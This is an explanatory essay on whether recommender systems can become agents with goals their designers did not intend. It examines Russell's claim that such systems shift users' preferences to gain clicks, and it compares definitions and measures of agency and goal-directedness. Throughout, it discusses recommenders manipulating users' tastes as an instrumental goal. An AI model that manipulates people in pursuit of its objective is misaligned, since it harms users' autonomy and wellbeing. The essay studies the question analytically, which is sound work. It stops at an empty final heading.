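# Whether recommender algorithms can act as agents with goals their designers did not intend

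## How recommenders work and what the claim about them says

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user, usually by predicting how the user will respond to each one. Recommenders choose what appears in the feeds of Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, the film rows on Netflix and the product suggestions on Amazon. Most are trained to increase a measured quantity, such as clicks or watch time, called the objective. Some AI researchers worry that a recommender can increase its objective by changing the people who use it.

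The best-known statement of that worry comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. His *Human Compatible* (2019), a book about keeping AI under human control, discusses the algorithms that choose content on social media. Their usual objective is to maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item. Russell writes that "the solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to learn what each user likes and show more of it. He argues that predictable users are easier to supply with items they will click on, and that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces the passage. Murray's *Algorithms That Change Us* also quotes Russell's concession that these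 algorithms "aren't particularly intelligent".

Some versions of the worry claim more than others. *Unknowable Manipulators* (2017) describes a "curator algorithm" that repeatedly decides which of the available content to show a user at a given moment, and warns that deep learning makes its strategies hard for people to supervise. An August 2019 magazine article by Russell, Olaf Groth and Mark Nitzberg blamed reinforcement learning specifically, according to a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, *Mark Nitzberg Publishes WIRED Article Advocating for an FDA for Algorithms* (2019). In his Reith Lectures, quoted in the New Statesman (2021), Russell said that users with more extreme preferences "seemed to be more predictable".

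In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, given to a US Senate subcommittee, Russell (2023) based the claim on theoretical analysis and simulations, and complained that the companies' secrecy rules out the large-scale experiments that would test it. He cited a paper he co-authored, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), which says that nobody has yet measured how far manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. His later *Stuart Russell Statement* is less qualified. It lists among present risks systems that modify people's preferences and personalities "in order to turn them into more predictable consumers of content". The words "in order to" imply a purpose, which is a much stronger claim than that recommendations affect people. Whether those words are justified depends partly on how the software works.

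### From catalogue to feed

*Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), an expert report for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, describes four stages in a recommender system. Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation then picks a small set of plausible items from a pool that can run to billions, so it uses little computation per item. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* puts the size of this set at a few hundred. Ranking gives each candidate a score representing the value of showing it to this user at this moment. Re-ranking adjusts the order for other purposes, such as keeping one source from filling the screen.

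In the traditional design the score is a weighted sum of predictions:

score(user, item) = w₁ · P(click) + w₂ · P(like) + w₃ · P(share) + …

Each P is a model's estimate of how likely the user is to respond to the item in that way. People at the company set the weights w. Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" formula of 2018 took this form, with an adjustment for how close the user was to the person posting. YouTube instead ranks by expected watch time, so a video that the user ignores counts as zero minutes and a video that the user leaves after one minute counts as one. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, say YouTube switched from clicks to watch time around 2011–2012. Moehring and colleagues also describe a more complex design, in which engineers assign a value to each kind of past behaviour and train a neural network to predict the value of showing a new item.

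The model bases its predictions on records of behaviour. In effect, it estimates how people similar to this user responded to items similar to this one, where "similar" mostly means having clicked on and watched the same things. The Knight First Amendment Institute calculates that somebody who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves records on more than half a million videos. Companies have hired hundreds of psychologists, but according to the institute, very little human insight into what makes a good recommendation goes into the ranking algorithms. Russell's claim could therefore be true even if nobody wrote a rule for making users predictable. The strategy would then have to come from the data or from how companies choose between versions of the software.

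Each time the system shows an item, it logs the item, its position, and what the user did. Engineers later retrain the model on the longer log, and the retrained model chooses what people see next. The log is a skewed sample of people's tastes because users can click only on what an earlier version displayed, and they pay more attention to the top of a feed. If recommendations change what users want, the next round of training data reflects their changed preferences.

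A/B testing forms a slower, outer loop around this one. A company randomly assigns users to the current version or a new one, compares the two groups on some metric and keeps the version that does better. This outer loop compares whole models or settings without regard to how they work inside. A one-week test cannot detect a change in taste that takes a year. Moehring and colleagues observe that companies reward product teams for short-term gains in usage. They want platforms to also run holdout experiments, in which some users go without design changes for twelve months or longer, so that slow effects have time to appear.

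### What each training method counts in an item's favour

Suppose a user watches a video today and clicks on six related ones next week. Training methods differ in whether they count those six clicks in favour of showing the first video.

In supervised prediction, the training data pair a situation (this user, this item, this time of day) with the response that followed, and training adjusts the model until its forecasts fit the recorded responses. Each item gets credit only for the response to that item. Training rewards accuracy rather than clicks, so correctly forecasting that nobody will click an item counts as much as correctly forecasting that everybody will. Clicks matter only afterwards, when the ranking step puts the items with the highest forecasts on top.

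A bandit algorithm learns from the results of its own choices. The name comes from a gambler who must divide his coins between the slot machine that has paid best so far and machines he has not yet tried. A recommender similarly chooses between showing more of what has worked and exploring, which means trying something new and learning from the response. The Knight First Amendment Institute notes that exploration may also lead the user to acquire an interest, and that TikTok is notable for emphasizing it. The reward here is the click itself. The standard bandit still treats every round as separate, so it credits next week's six clicks to the items that received them. Researchers call a learner myopic if it credits a recommendation only with the immediate response, so bandits and supervised predictors are both myopic.

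Reinforcement learning can count the six clicks. Training adjusts a policy, the rule that turns what the system knows about a user into a recommendation, so that it earns more reward over a sequence of actions. Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, gives the usual formulation: the designer supplies a reward function and a discount factor, and the system learns the policy that maximises the expected value of

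r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present recommendation (say, 1 for a click and 0 for none), r₁ is the reward for the next one, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much weight a reward gets when it comes one step later. When γ = 0, only r₀ counts, so the learner is myopic.

Some invented numbers show the difference. A familiar item has a 10 per cent chance of a click and leaves the user unchanged. An unfamiliar item has only an 8 per cent chance, but it moves the user into a state in which every later recommendation has a 12 per cent chance. A myopic learner compares 0.10 with 0.08 and shows the familiar item every time. With γ = 0.9 and an endless run of recommendations, the familiar item is worth 0.10 / (1 − 0.9) = 1.00 and the unfamiliar one is worth 0.08 + 0.9 × 0.12 / (1 − 0.9) = 1.16, so the learner shows the unfamiliar item.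 The two are worth the same at γ = 0.5. The calculation counts only clicks, so the result is the same whether the change in the user is good or bad for him.

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) says that reinforcement learning would keep people on a site by making them easier to engage, whereas prediction looks for content that engages them as they are. Carroll and colleagues point out that myopic systems can also influence users in systematic and undesirable ways. However, the training of a myopic system does not reward it for doing so.

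### Three readings of "a goal the designers did not intend"

A recommender system could change what its users want without anyone at the company planning it, as a side effect of the objective the designers chose. For example, a system might show football clips to a man who clicks on them, and after a year he cares about little else. The system would have shown him the same clips even if they had no effect on his tastes. The designers did not foresee the result, but the system was only optimizing the objective they chose.

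The change could also be an instrumental goal, an outcome that a system pursues because it helps to reach another outcome. In that case, the system chooses clips that make a user obsessed with football in order to get more clicks, and it would stop doing so if keener fans no longer clicked more. Russell's wording calls for this reading, since he said in his 2023 testimony that the algorithms manipulate users "with the goal of making the user more predictable".

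A stranger possibility is that the learned model has a final goal other than clicks. Training selects a model for its results, whatever produces them. A trained model might therefore itself search for actions that serve some goal it represents, and that goal might only have happened to coincide with clicks during training. Researchers call such a model a learned optimiser. If its goal were long sessions, it would keep lengthening sessions even when this reduced clicks. Russell's claim about recommenders does not depend on this possibility. He comes closest to it when discussing large language models, the systems behind chatbots. He told the senators that these may be forming their own objectives, since they learn to imitate people who write to persuade, sell or win office. That argument does not apply directly to a model that learns from clicks.

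### Russell's argument in six premises

Russell states his argument in a few sentences, but filling in the missing steps gives six premises. They cover, in order, what the objective rewards, how recommendations can affect people, what a learning process finds and keeps, and a question of terminology. Any one of them could be false while the others are true.

1. *The objective rewards responses over time.* Tomorrow's click has to count in favour of what the system shows today. The premise is false of any system for which both training and A/B testing look only at the immediate response. Russell is not consistent about it. The passage in the book speaks of maximising click-through, which could mean one click or a thousand, while in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* the algorithms manipulate people in pursuit of a "long-term objective".

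2. *Some user states yield more responses than others.* Russell's candidate is predictability, and his evidence that extreme users are more predictable is, in the testimony, common sense. Predictability cannot be enough by itself, since a user who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable. Carroll and colleagues offer two other reasons why some preferences are easier to satisfy: a platform may hold more content for some tastes, and a strong taste for one kind of content may bring more engagement than a neutral one. The premise is false if users respond at about the same rate in every state that they could reach, once the system has adapted to them.

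3. *Recommendations can move users into those states.* This fails if tastes hold steady whatever the feed contains, or if they change only for reasons that ranking does not touch, such as age and friends. It can also fail in a less obvious way. Introducing somebody to an unknown YouTube channel makes later clicks on its videos more likely, but the person may want just what he wanted before and merely know better where to find it. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing* insists on this distinction between information and a preference shift, a change in what a user wants that the recommender caused. One reply there doubts that the line is sharp, and asks on which side of it the division over abortion would fall. In *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), an incentive to control users' opinions requires both that content influences opinion and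 that opinion influences the objective, which is roughly this premise and the one before it.

4. *The learner can detect this and credit it.* The shift has to leave a trace in the data that stands out from the noise, and training has to assign the later clicks to the earlier recommendation. A shift that is too small or too slow would make the premise false, and so would a myopic method, unless A/B tests ran for long enough to do the detecting in its place. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, platforms rely on engagement because they have no good way to connect a single choice of post with its long-term effects. It also reports that on most platforms users engage with less than 1 per cent of the posts that the system recommends, and with a little over 5 per cent on TikTok, so any trace would sit among a great many non-responses.

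5. *Training or selection adopts the policy because of that effect.* A policy might change its users, and gain clicks by it, and still owe its place to something else. Another reply to *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing* proposes a test. Suppose that extreme political content did not make people's views more predictable. Would training then select a model that showed less of it? The writer guessed that it would select the same model, because such content gets clicks in the short term anyway, and admitted that the guess might be wrong. If it is right, the premise is false and the change in users is a side effect.

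6. *A system of which all this holds is an agent with an unintended goal.* Experiments on users cannot settle this one, because it turns on what "agent" and "goal" mean. For Russell an agent is anything that perceives and acts, thermostats and corporations included, and by that standard every recommender system qualifies before the argument has begun. The premise is false if having a goal takes something more that a click-maximising policy might lack, such as a representation of the outcome. It is also false if the goal properly belongs to the company, or if people there noticed what the policy did to users and kept it for that reason, in which case the goal was not unintended.

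## What makes a system an agent

Russell's broad definition of an agent covers every recommender, but under a narrower definition the sixth premise of his argument could be false. Philosophers have mostly modeled agency on human intentional action, and Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, observes that this makes it hard to give a positive account of simpler kinds of agency. The four definitions below were all meant to cover simpler systems too, but they differ on whether recommenders are agents.

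An imaginary video app will help compare them. Its myopic ranking model recommends the clip each user is most likely to click on. One user is the man from the earlier example, who, after a year of football clips, cares about little except football.

### A program with a model and a reward

Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018), in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, define an intelligent software agent as any program that meets three conditions. One can describe it as having a model of its environment, it uses the model to take actions that achieve its goals, and it gathers information with which to update the model. In the cases they study, the environment includes a person, and the program's reward depends on what that person does. The program picks the action a with the highest expected utility in the present state s:

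EU(a, s) = Σ P(s′ | a, s) · U(a, s′)

The sum runs over every state s′ that might follow. P is the program's estimate of how likely each one is, and U is the value of reaching it. For the video app, a is a clip, s is what the app has recorded about the user, and s′ is either a click or no click. If a click is worth 1 and no click is worth 0, a clip's expected utility is its estimated chance of being clicked. The app therefore qualifies as an agent, provided its model keeps learning. The standard for having a model is low, and Burr and colleagues see no reason to expect such a program to work out the consequences of each action, since a learned rule of thumb can do as well.

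In this definition, engineers choose the goal U and keep it fixed, while the estimates P may come from hand-written rules, A/B tests or machine learning. Burr and colleagues note that a recommender's goal can be described either as showing relevant items or as raising the click-through rate, and that the technical literature often conflates the two. Clickbait meets the second goal but not the first, because users click on it and find nothing useful.

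Burr and colleagues treat lasting changes in users as "second-order effects", which may arise unintentionally as the program pursues a short-term goal. Repeated exposure can alter a user's beliefs or, as in behavioural addiction, what he finds rewarding. The football enthusiast would be an example of the second. On this account the app is an agent, but its unintended effect on him is not one of its goals. They do allow that a design process might arrive by chance at a highly effective rule of thumb and then exploit it. Such a rule could work by changing users. Their definition does not settle whether changing users would then be a goal of the program or still a side effect.

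### A system that maintains itself

A much stricter definition comes from work on the simplest living things. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), require three things of an agent:

- *Individuality*: the system itself sets the boundary between it and its surroundings.
- *Interactional asymmetry*: the system is an active source of what happens between it and its environment.
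- *Normativity*: the system regulates this activity according to norms, so that it can succeed or fail.

One definition describes an agent as an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates its exchanges with its environment and helps to sustain itself by doing so. Even a very simple protocell can qualify. The definition combines three conditions, the third of which includes adaptation. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) lists adaptation separately as a fourth.

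The video app does not clearly meet the condition of individuality. Barandiaran and colleagues contrast a cell with a "workplace" made up of a table, a pen, a computer and a lamp, which form one system only because somebody finds it useful to group them. Similarly, nothing in the software determines whether "the recommender" is the ranking model, the model together with the software that picks its candidates, or all of that plus the click log and the retraining job.

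The app better meets the requirement that an agent be the source of its actions. A system can meet this requirement by steering, even if something else supplies the energy. The wind carries a gliding bird, for example, but the bird steers with small movements of its wings. The app similarly steers a session that the user started.

The app does not meet the requirement for norms, at least if norms have to come from a system's own need to keep going. A cell that stops pumping out ions can burst. If nobody clicks on anything for a week, the company is in trouble, but the ranking model does not change. A defender of the app's agency could reply that the app helps to sustain itself because clicks bring in the money that pays for its servers. But the company collects that money and pays for the servers, so the company, including its software, is a better candidate for agency than the app.

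Barandiaran and colleagues do not restrict agency to living organisms, so some future program might meet their conditions. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) keeps the link between agency and self-maintenance and traces agency from protocells to human autonomy. Present recommenders are not agents on these terms. That does little to settle Russell's claim, because the reasons have nothing to do with whether a recommender steers its users. A program that does not maintain itself could still be kept in use because it makes people obsessive.

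### Behaviour that a goal explains

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we may ascribe goals to a system, whatever it is made of, when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. We can predict a falling stone from the laws of physics, but it is easier to predict a chess player by assuming that he wants to win and working out what a sensible person with that aim would do. Dennett called this second strategy the intentional stance, which means treating something "as if it were a rational agent" with beliefs and desires.

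Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the idea into a calculation. They describe a "device" by the rule that links its inputs to its outputs, and an "agent" by the function that it optimises. An observer starts with even odds between the two descriptions, watches what the system does, and applies Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

M_agent is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the goals under consideration, and M_device is the same average over all the input-output rules. In the most general version, a rule that takes ℓ bits to write down gets a starting weight of 2^−ℓ, which gives long rules little influence. In a small test world, a triangle moves among four coloured balloons. The observer weighs four possible goals, one for each balloon, against about 10¹⁴ fixed rules for the triangle's next move. Whether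 a goal or a rule fits better depends on the path the triangle takes.

A stone is better described by physics than by goals, because saying that it "wants" to reach the ground does not explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is better described as an agent. It can play well by reacting to the position, without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts a good deal of what it does.

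The app's ranking model resembles the AlphaGo network. Its weights would fill many pages, but we can predict most of what it does from the short description "it shows people what they are most likely to click on." Orseau and colleagues leave out a third strategy of Dennett's, the design stance, which means predicting what a system will do from what its makers built it to do. This is a serious alternative for a recommender, because anyone who knows that the engineers built it to show people what they are most likely to click on can make the same predictions without ascribing a goal to it.

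A later measure gives a degree of goal-directedness instead of a probability of agency. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, call it maximum entropy goal-directedness. A decision is goal-directed towards some utility function U to the extent that one can predict it by supposing that it optimises U. For each level of success on U, they take the policy that reaches that level and is otherwise as random as possible. They find which of these policies best predicts the actual behaviour, and subtract the score of a blind guess. For a single choice among n options this gives

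MEG = max E[log π(choice | what the system observes) − log(1/n)]

where π ranges over those policies and E averages over the system's actual behaviour. Their example is a mouse that can see whether a piece of cheese lies to its left or its right. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores log 2, about 0.69. One that goes there 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores 0.

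The same calculation for the video app shows where the measure works and where it fails. Suppose half the users like football, half like cookery, and the app always shows people the kind of clip they already like. Suppose also that every clip makes its viewer somewhat more interested in its subject, by the same amount in both groups.

- *Clicks.* The app always makes the best choice, so it scores 0.69.
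- *Turning people into football fans.* A system with this aim would treat both groups alike. No policy of that kind predicts the app's choices better than a blind guess, so the score is 0, although the app does make half its users keener on football.
- *Narrowing each user's interests.* Showing people more of what they like is also the best way to do this, so the score is again 0.69.

The app's engineers did not intend to narrow anyone's interests, and training did not reward narrowing them. The score is high only because narrowing correlates with clicks. MacDermott and colleagues recognise this problem and distinguish true goals from spurious ones, which predict behaviour in one setting, perhaps because they correlate with the true goals. They suggest that changing the setting may tell the two apart.

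In another of their experiments, set in a grid world with a cliff, widening the target area from one square to four lowered the best policy's score for pursuing the target. The wider target was easier to reach, and success at an easy goal is weak evidence that a system is pursuing it. Similarly, if almost any feed would narrow people's tastes, then the fact that a recommender's feed narrows them is little evidence that the recommender aims to do so.

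For one measure of goal-directedness, a theorem shows that if some variables carry all of the dependence between a decision and a later outcome, the decision is at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the outcome. Suppose today's clip can affect next year's clicks only through the user's tastes next month. A system strongly directed at next year's clicks must then score at least as highly for next month's tastes, so a researcher could find evidence of the long-term aim without waiting a year. The researcher would need to be able to run different policies on users, though, because nobody can compute the measure from logs alone.

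### Whether the system would act differently in a different world

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit fits this definition because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues argue that a measure that looks only at what a system actually does, such as that of Orseau and colleagues, may mistakenly count the rock as an agent.

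Their version of the mouse example shows how the test separates a final goal from an instrumental one. The mouse stands on ice in the middle of three squares. When it chooses a side, it has a 0.75 probability of ending up there and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so the mouse does best to go right. If the ice became so slippery that the mouse usually slid the wrong way, a mouse that knew this would head left. Its policy thus responds to how its choices affect its position. If its position no longer affected whether it got any cheese, the mouse would stop adjusting to the ice, which shows that it cared about position only as a means. The cheese is a final goal because the mouse would respond to the cheese's location even if getting the cheese led to nothing further.

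The test requires that the system can find out about a change in what its actions do, for instance through repeated trials. If somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat by itself is not an agent. The thermostat together with the process that created it does pass, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the heater. By the same reasoning, Kenton and colleagues count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the learned policy, because it is frozen after training and cannot adapt to such a change.

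The same applies to the video app's ranking model. Suppose engineers train it once and leave it alone, and users then tire of the clips it ranks highest. It will keep giving those clips the same scores in the same circumstances. If the engineers retrain it every night, the new clicks change the scores and the app shows different clips. On any single day, the frozen model and the retrained one could have identical parameters, and the only difference would be that engineers keep retraining one of them.

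| System | Has a model, acts on it and learns | Maintains itself | A goal is the best explanation | Would adapt to a changed world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock that blocks a pipe | No | No | Possibly, by accident | No |
| Thermostat | No | No | Borderline | Only together with its designers |
| Frozen ranking model | In part: it no longer learns | No | Probably | Generally no |
| Same model, retrained daily | Yes | No | Probably | Yes, together with its training |

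Kenton and colleagues give the verdicts on the rock, the thermostat and frozen policies in the last column. Most of the other entries follow from applying each definition as originally stated. The last two columns differ on the frozen model. Treating it as wanting clicks helps predict what it will show tomorrow, but if clicks began to depend on something else, that prediction would fail and the model would not correct itself.

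### An agent with respect to which outcome

The table's last entry needs qualifying because a retrained recommender may adapt to changes in one effect of its recommendations and ignore changes in another. The earlier comparison of training methods, which used invented numbers, gives an example. The myopic learner showed the familiar item, which had a 10 per cent chance of a click. The learner with a discount factor of 0.9 showed the unfamiliar item, which had only an 8 per cent chance but moved the user into a state where every later recommendation had a 12 per cent chance.

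If the user still moves into the new state but clicks there only 10 per cent of the time, and both systems retrain, the unfamiliar item is worth 0.08 + 0.9 × 0.10 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.98 to the far-sighted learner, against 1.00 for the familiar one. The far-sighted learner therefore switches to the familiar item. It had been moving users into the new state for the extra clicks, and it stops once those clicks are gone. The myopic learner still compares 0.10 with 0.08, so its choice doesn't change. It would make the same choice if the later click rate were 50 per cent or zero.

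If the unfamiliar item's own chance of a click rises from 8 to 11 per cent, however, retraining makes the myopic system show that item. The system and its training together are therefore an agent with respect to immediate clicks, but not with respect to what users will be like later. They can change people's tastes a great deal and still fail the test for that outcome, as the video app does with the football enthusiast.

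Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposal to reward a recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. The proposal was meant to remove any incentive to change those opinions, but they point out that whether it does so depends on how the model was made. If engineers fitted it to the clicks of past users, as is common in practice, those clicks already reflect how people's opinions changed when they saw the content, because some influence works very fast. If people had reacted differently, the predictions would have been different, and so would the recommendations. On this reading, the system influences opinion in a goal-directed way even though it isn't rewarded for actual clicks.

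The video app's model also learns from past clicks, so the point applies to it too. If a headline makes people angry and the anger makes them click, retraining will make the model favour such headlines. The app then adapts to its influence on the user's state of mind, as long as that influence occurs before the click credited to the headline. It does not adapt in this way to its influence on tastes that take months to form, because they develop after that click.

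Slow changes in users' tastes eventually reach the training data, and next year's model will show the new football fanatics more football. It would do the same if a World Cup, rather than the recommender, had made them fanatics, so it is adjusting to the tastes it finds, not using its power to create them. If the company also used long A/B tests to choose between versions of the app, the system being examined would have to include that slower process.

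### Whether the answer depends on who is looking

All of this relied on choices about what to include in the system and what to measure. Abel and colleagues argue that no measurement of agency can avoid such choices, and that they are arbitrary. They call a set of them a reference frame and go through the conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues one at a time:

- *Boundary.* A person who uses a stick to feel his way might or might not count the stick as part of himself. With a boundary around the ranking model alone, the video app cannot adapt. If the boundary takes in the nightly retraining, it can.
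- *Source of action.* The causal test gives different results for different sets of variables, as Kenton and colleagues themselves say.
- *Goals.* A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has, if one likes, the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. Any behaviour is also consistent with a reward that is zero whatever happens.
- *Adaptation.* A frozen model shows a user different clips as his viewing history grows, although the rule that turns histories into clips stays the same. Whether that counts as adapting depends on which changes one has decided to count.

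Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof for later.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, reach a similar view using the mouse example. The mouse's behaviour in the grid is consistent with wanting this piece of cheese, wanting any cheese, or just wanting to stop being hungry. A recommender's goal is similarly ambiguous, since it could be a click, a click within ten seconds, or a click from somebody who will come back tomorrow. They also object that the causal models assume a single agent in a passive environment. When two agents respond to each other, the calculations soon become intractable. The objection is fair for recommenders, because their users have their own aims and may scroll past a video to influence what comes next.

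Looking inside a system may not reveal its goal either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is evidence that a goal can't be read directly from the raw weights, though Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that their choice of classifier may explain the result. The finding does not affect tests in which researchers change the system's environment and observe what it does.

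The answers depend on a frame, but they are not arbitrary once somebody has stated it. Speed is also relative to a frame, and a car's speed relative to the road is still a definite number that two people can check. Kenton and colleagues, writing before either of these critiques, conceded that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on the variables in the model. They advised choosing variables that can clearly be measured and changed, with values that cover every possibility without overlap, and such that no value of one variable rules out a value of another. Their examples of suitable variables include the content a recommender selects and a user's preferences.

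If a model of the video app leaves out users' tastes, no test on it can show that the app aims to influence them. Kenton and colleagues show that when a goal is missing from a model, their method labels the goal's direct causes as goals instead. So if the model includes tastes but leaves out the later clicks they lead to, the method will label tastes as the final goal. Judging Russell's claim requires a model that includes both tastes and later clicks.

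The claim that a recommender makes users more predictable in order to get more clicks already specifies an outcome and an objective. It leaves open where the system's boundary lies, but researchers can state the result for each choice, since the model would adapt only if its retraining counts as part of the system. They may still disagree about how to measure a preference, or how to change a recommendation's effect on a preference without changing anything else, but these are ordinary experimental difficulties. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that measures of goal-directedness may be useful in practice, provided that researchers state their assumptions up front and keep to suitable settings.

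### What "autonomous" adds

Writers on recommenders often call them autonomous agents, but "autonomous" has at least three meanings. In the weakest sense, a system is autonomous if it makes decisions without a person approving each one. Burr and colleagues use the word in roughly this way, for a program that is the "locus of a decision-making process" designed to pursue some goal. Recommenders are autonomous in this sense, since nobody could review every ranking before users see it.

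In 1995, Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings treated autonomy as one of several properties of an agent. Their "weak notion" of agency, as *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) recounts, combines autonomy with the ability to interact with other agents, respond promptly to the environment, and take the initiative in pursuing goals. Their stronger notion adds human-like properties such as belief, intention and obligation. A system could therefore be autonomous and still lack most of what people mean by "agent".

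A stricter sense of agency requires a system to pursue its own goals. Barandiaran and colleagues quote a 1996 definition by Stan Franklin and Art Graesser, which says that an autonomous agent acts over time "in pursuit of its own agenda" and to affect what it will sense in the future. The video app meets neither requirement. Its engineers chose its objective, and although its recommendations affect the behaviour it will later record, it does not choose them for that reason. A far-sighted learner meets the second requirement whenever it picks an item because of the state the item will leave the user in. Its agenda would still come from the company, except for any instrumental goals it had learned in training that nobody at the company had asked for.

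Barandiaran and colleagues use an even stricter definition of autonomy, under which a system must produce and maintain itself. No recommender does that, but Russell's claim does not depend on it. A program that runs on a company's servers and works towards an objective the company chose could still have learned to change its users to reach that objective.

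## When changing the user serves the objective

Suppose a recommender shows a user one of two items in each of ten rounds. Item X has a 0.40 chance of a click every time it appears. Item Y has a 0.10 chance the first three times, after which the user has acquired a taste for it and the chance rises to 0.60. Always showing X earns 10 × 0.40 = 4.0 expected clicks, and always showing Y earns 3 × 0.10 + 7 × 0.60 = 4.5.

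The example satisfies the first three premises of Russell's argument. The objective includes later clicks, a user who likes Y clicks more, and recommendations can lead him to like Y. Changing his tastes therefore raises the algorithm's score on the objective, even though the objective doesn't refer to tastes.

A myopic learner compares 0.40 with 0.10 and shows X every time. If the user had picked up the taste for Y somewhere else, the same learner would compare 0.40 with 0.60 and show Y. It exploits a taste that already exists but never gives up immediate clicks to create one.

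Which item is better depends on how many rounds the objective counts. Over seven rounds, always showing Y yields 2.7 expected clicks, against 2.8 for X. Y is ahead from eight rounds on, when the totals are 3.3 and 3.2. If the rounds have no fixed end, the better item depends on the discount factor γ. Always showing X is then worth 0.40 / (1 − γ), and always showing Y is worth (0.10 + 0.50γ³) / (1 − γ). Y is worth more when γ³ exceeds 0.6, or when γ is above about 0.84.

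A learner also has to detect the gain. Suppose it starts by mostly showing X and shows Y at random in 5 per cent of rounds. Only about 1.2 per cent of users will see Y at least three times in ten rounds, and about 0.1 per cent will see it a fourth time, when the higher chance of a click first applies. Almost all the data on Y come from people who have not acquired the taste, so its recorded click rate stays close to 0.10 and the learner may never detect the gain. A platform with ten million users would still have about 10,000 who had seen Y four times, but the system could learn from them only if it tracked how often each person had seen Y.

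Russell's own explanation, predictability, does not apply here. A click with a 0.60 chance is as hard to forecast as one with a 0.40 chance, and both are harder to forecast than one with a 0.10 chance. Always showing Y therefore makes the user's response to it less predictable than at the start, but still earns more clicks. Predictability would matter if the recommender had to guess which of thousands of items the user wanted.

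Y could be chess videos, which are dull until the viewer has learned the rules, or extremist videos, which repel the viewer at first. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so an incentive to shift tastes is not necessarily an incentive to manipulate. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, makes the same point with a system that can turn a user who never wants to see conspiracy material into a conspiracy theorist who always wants to see it. The paper shows that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence seem desirable. Whether the system has treated the user well may therefore depend on facts that the mathematics leaves out.

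### How general the result is

Carroll and colleagues also prove a general version of the result for a user with two possible states of mind, who starts in one and moves permanently to the other when the system takes a certain action. If the system can earn a higher average reward per round after the change than it ever could without it, and the planning horizon is long enough, every optimal policy brings the change about. In the example, the average is 0.60 with the change and 0.40 without it, and the third showing of Y causes the change.

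The theorem holds however many clicks are lost in changing the user, because a one-off loss does not affect a long-run average. If X's chance of a click were 0.59 instead of 0.40, the theorem would still apply, but Y would not pull ahead until after 150 rounds.

A longer planning horizon can also discourage harmful influence. Clickbait gets clicks today but erodes the user's trust, which lowers engagement later. A recommender with a longer horizon would learn to avoid the clickbait that a myopic one would keep choosing. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

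In *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, Dean and Morgenstern (2022) model tastes that move a little with every item. They represent the user's tastes as a vector p and an item as a vector q, both of length 1, with coordinates for attributes such as a film's genre. How much the user likes the item is the inner product p·q, which runs from −1 to 1. After he consumes it, his new tastes are

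p + η(p·q)q

rescaled to length 1, where η sets the size of the step. An item he likes pulls his tastes towards it, and one he dislikes pushes them away. If the system keeps showing one item, his liking L for it after t showings follows from his initial liking L₀:

1/L² − 1 = (1/L₀² − 1) / (1 + η)²ᵗ

With η = 0.1 and an initial liking of 0.2, the user's liking reaches 0.47 after ten showings, 0.81 after twenty and 0.99 after forty. A recommender can therefore do almost as well as possible by finding one thing the user mildly likes and repeating it, while knowing hardly anything else about him. An item that matched his original tastes perfectly would have scored 1 from the beginning without changing him, so in this model changing his tastes raises the score only because the catalogue has no such item.

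A myopic learner has the same effect on him. It shows the item he likes best, which makes him like that item more, so it shows the item again. His tastes move all the way to the item. This large change is a side effect, because the learner gave no weight to the later clicks it would bring. The model leaves out boredom, though Dean and Morgenstern acknowledge that people quickly tire of recommendations that are too similar. If users got bored enough, repeating one item would stop working.

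### Tracing an incentive through a diagram

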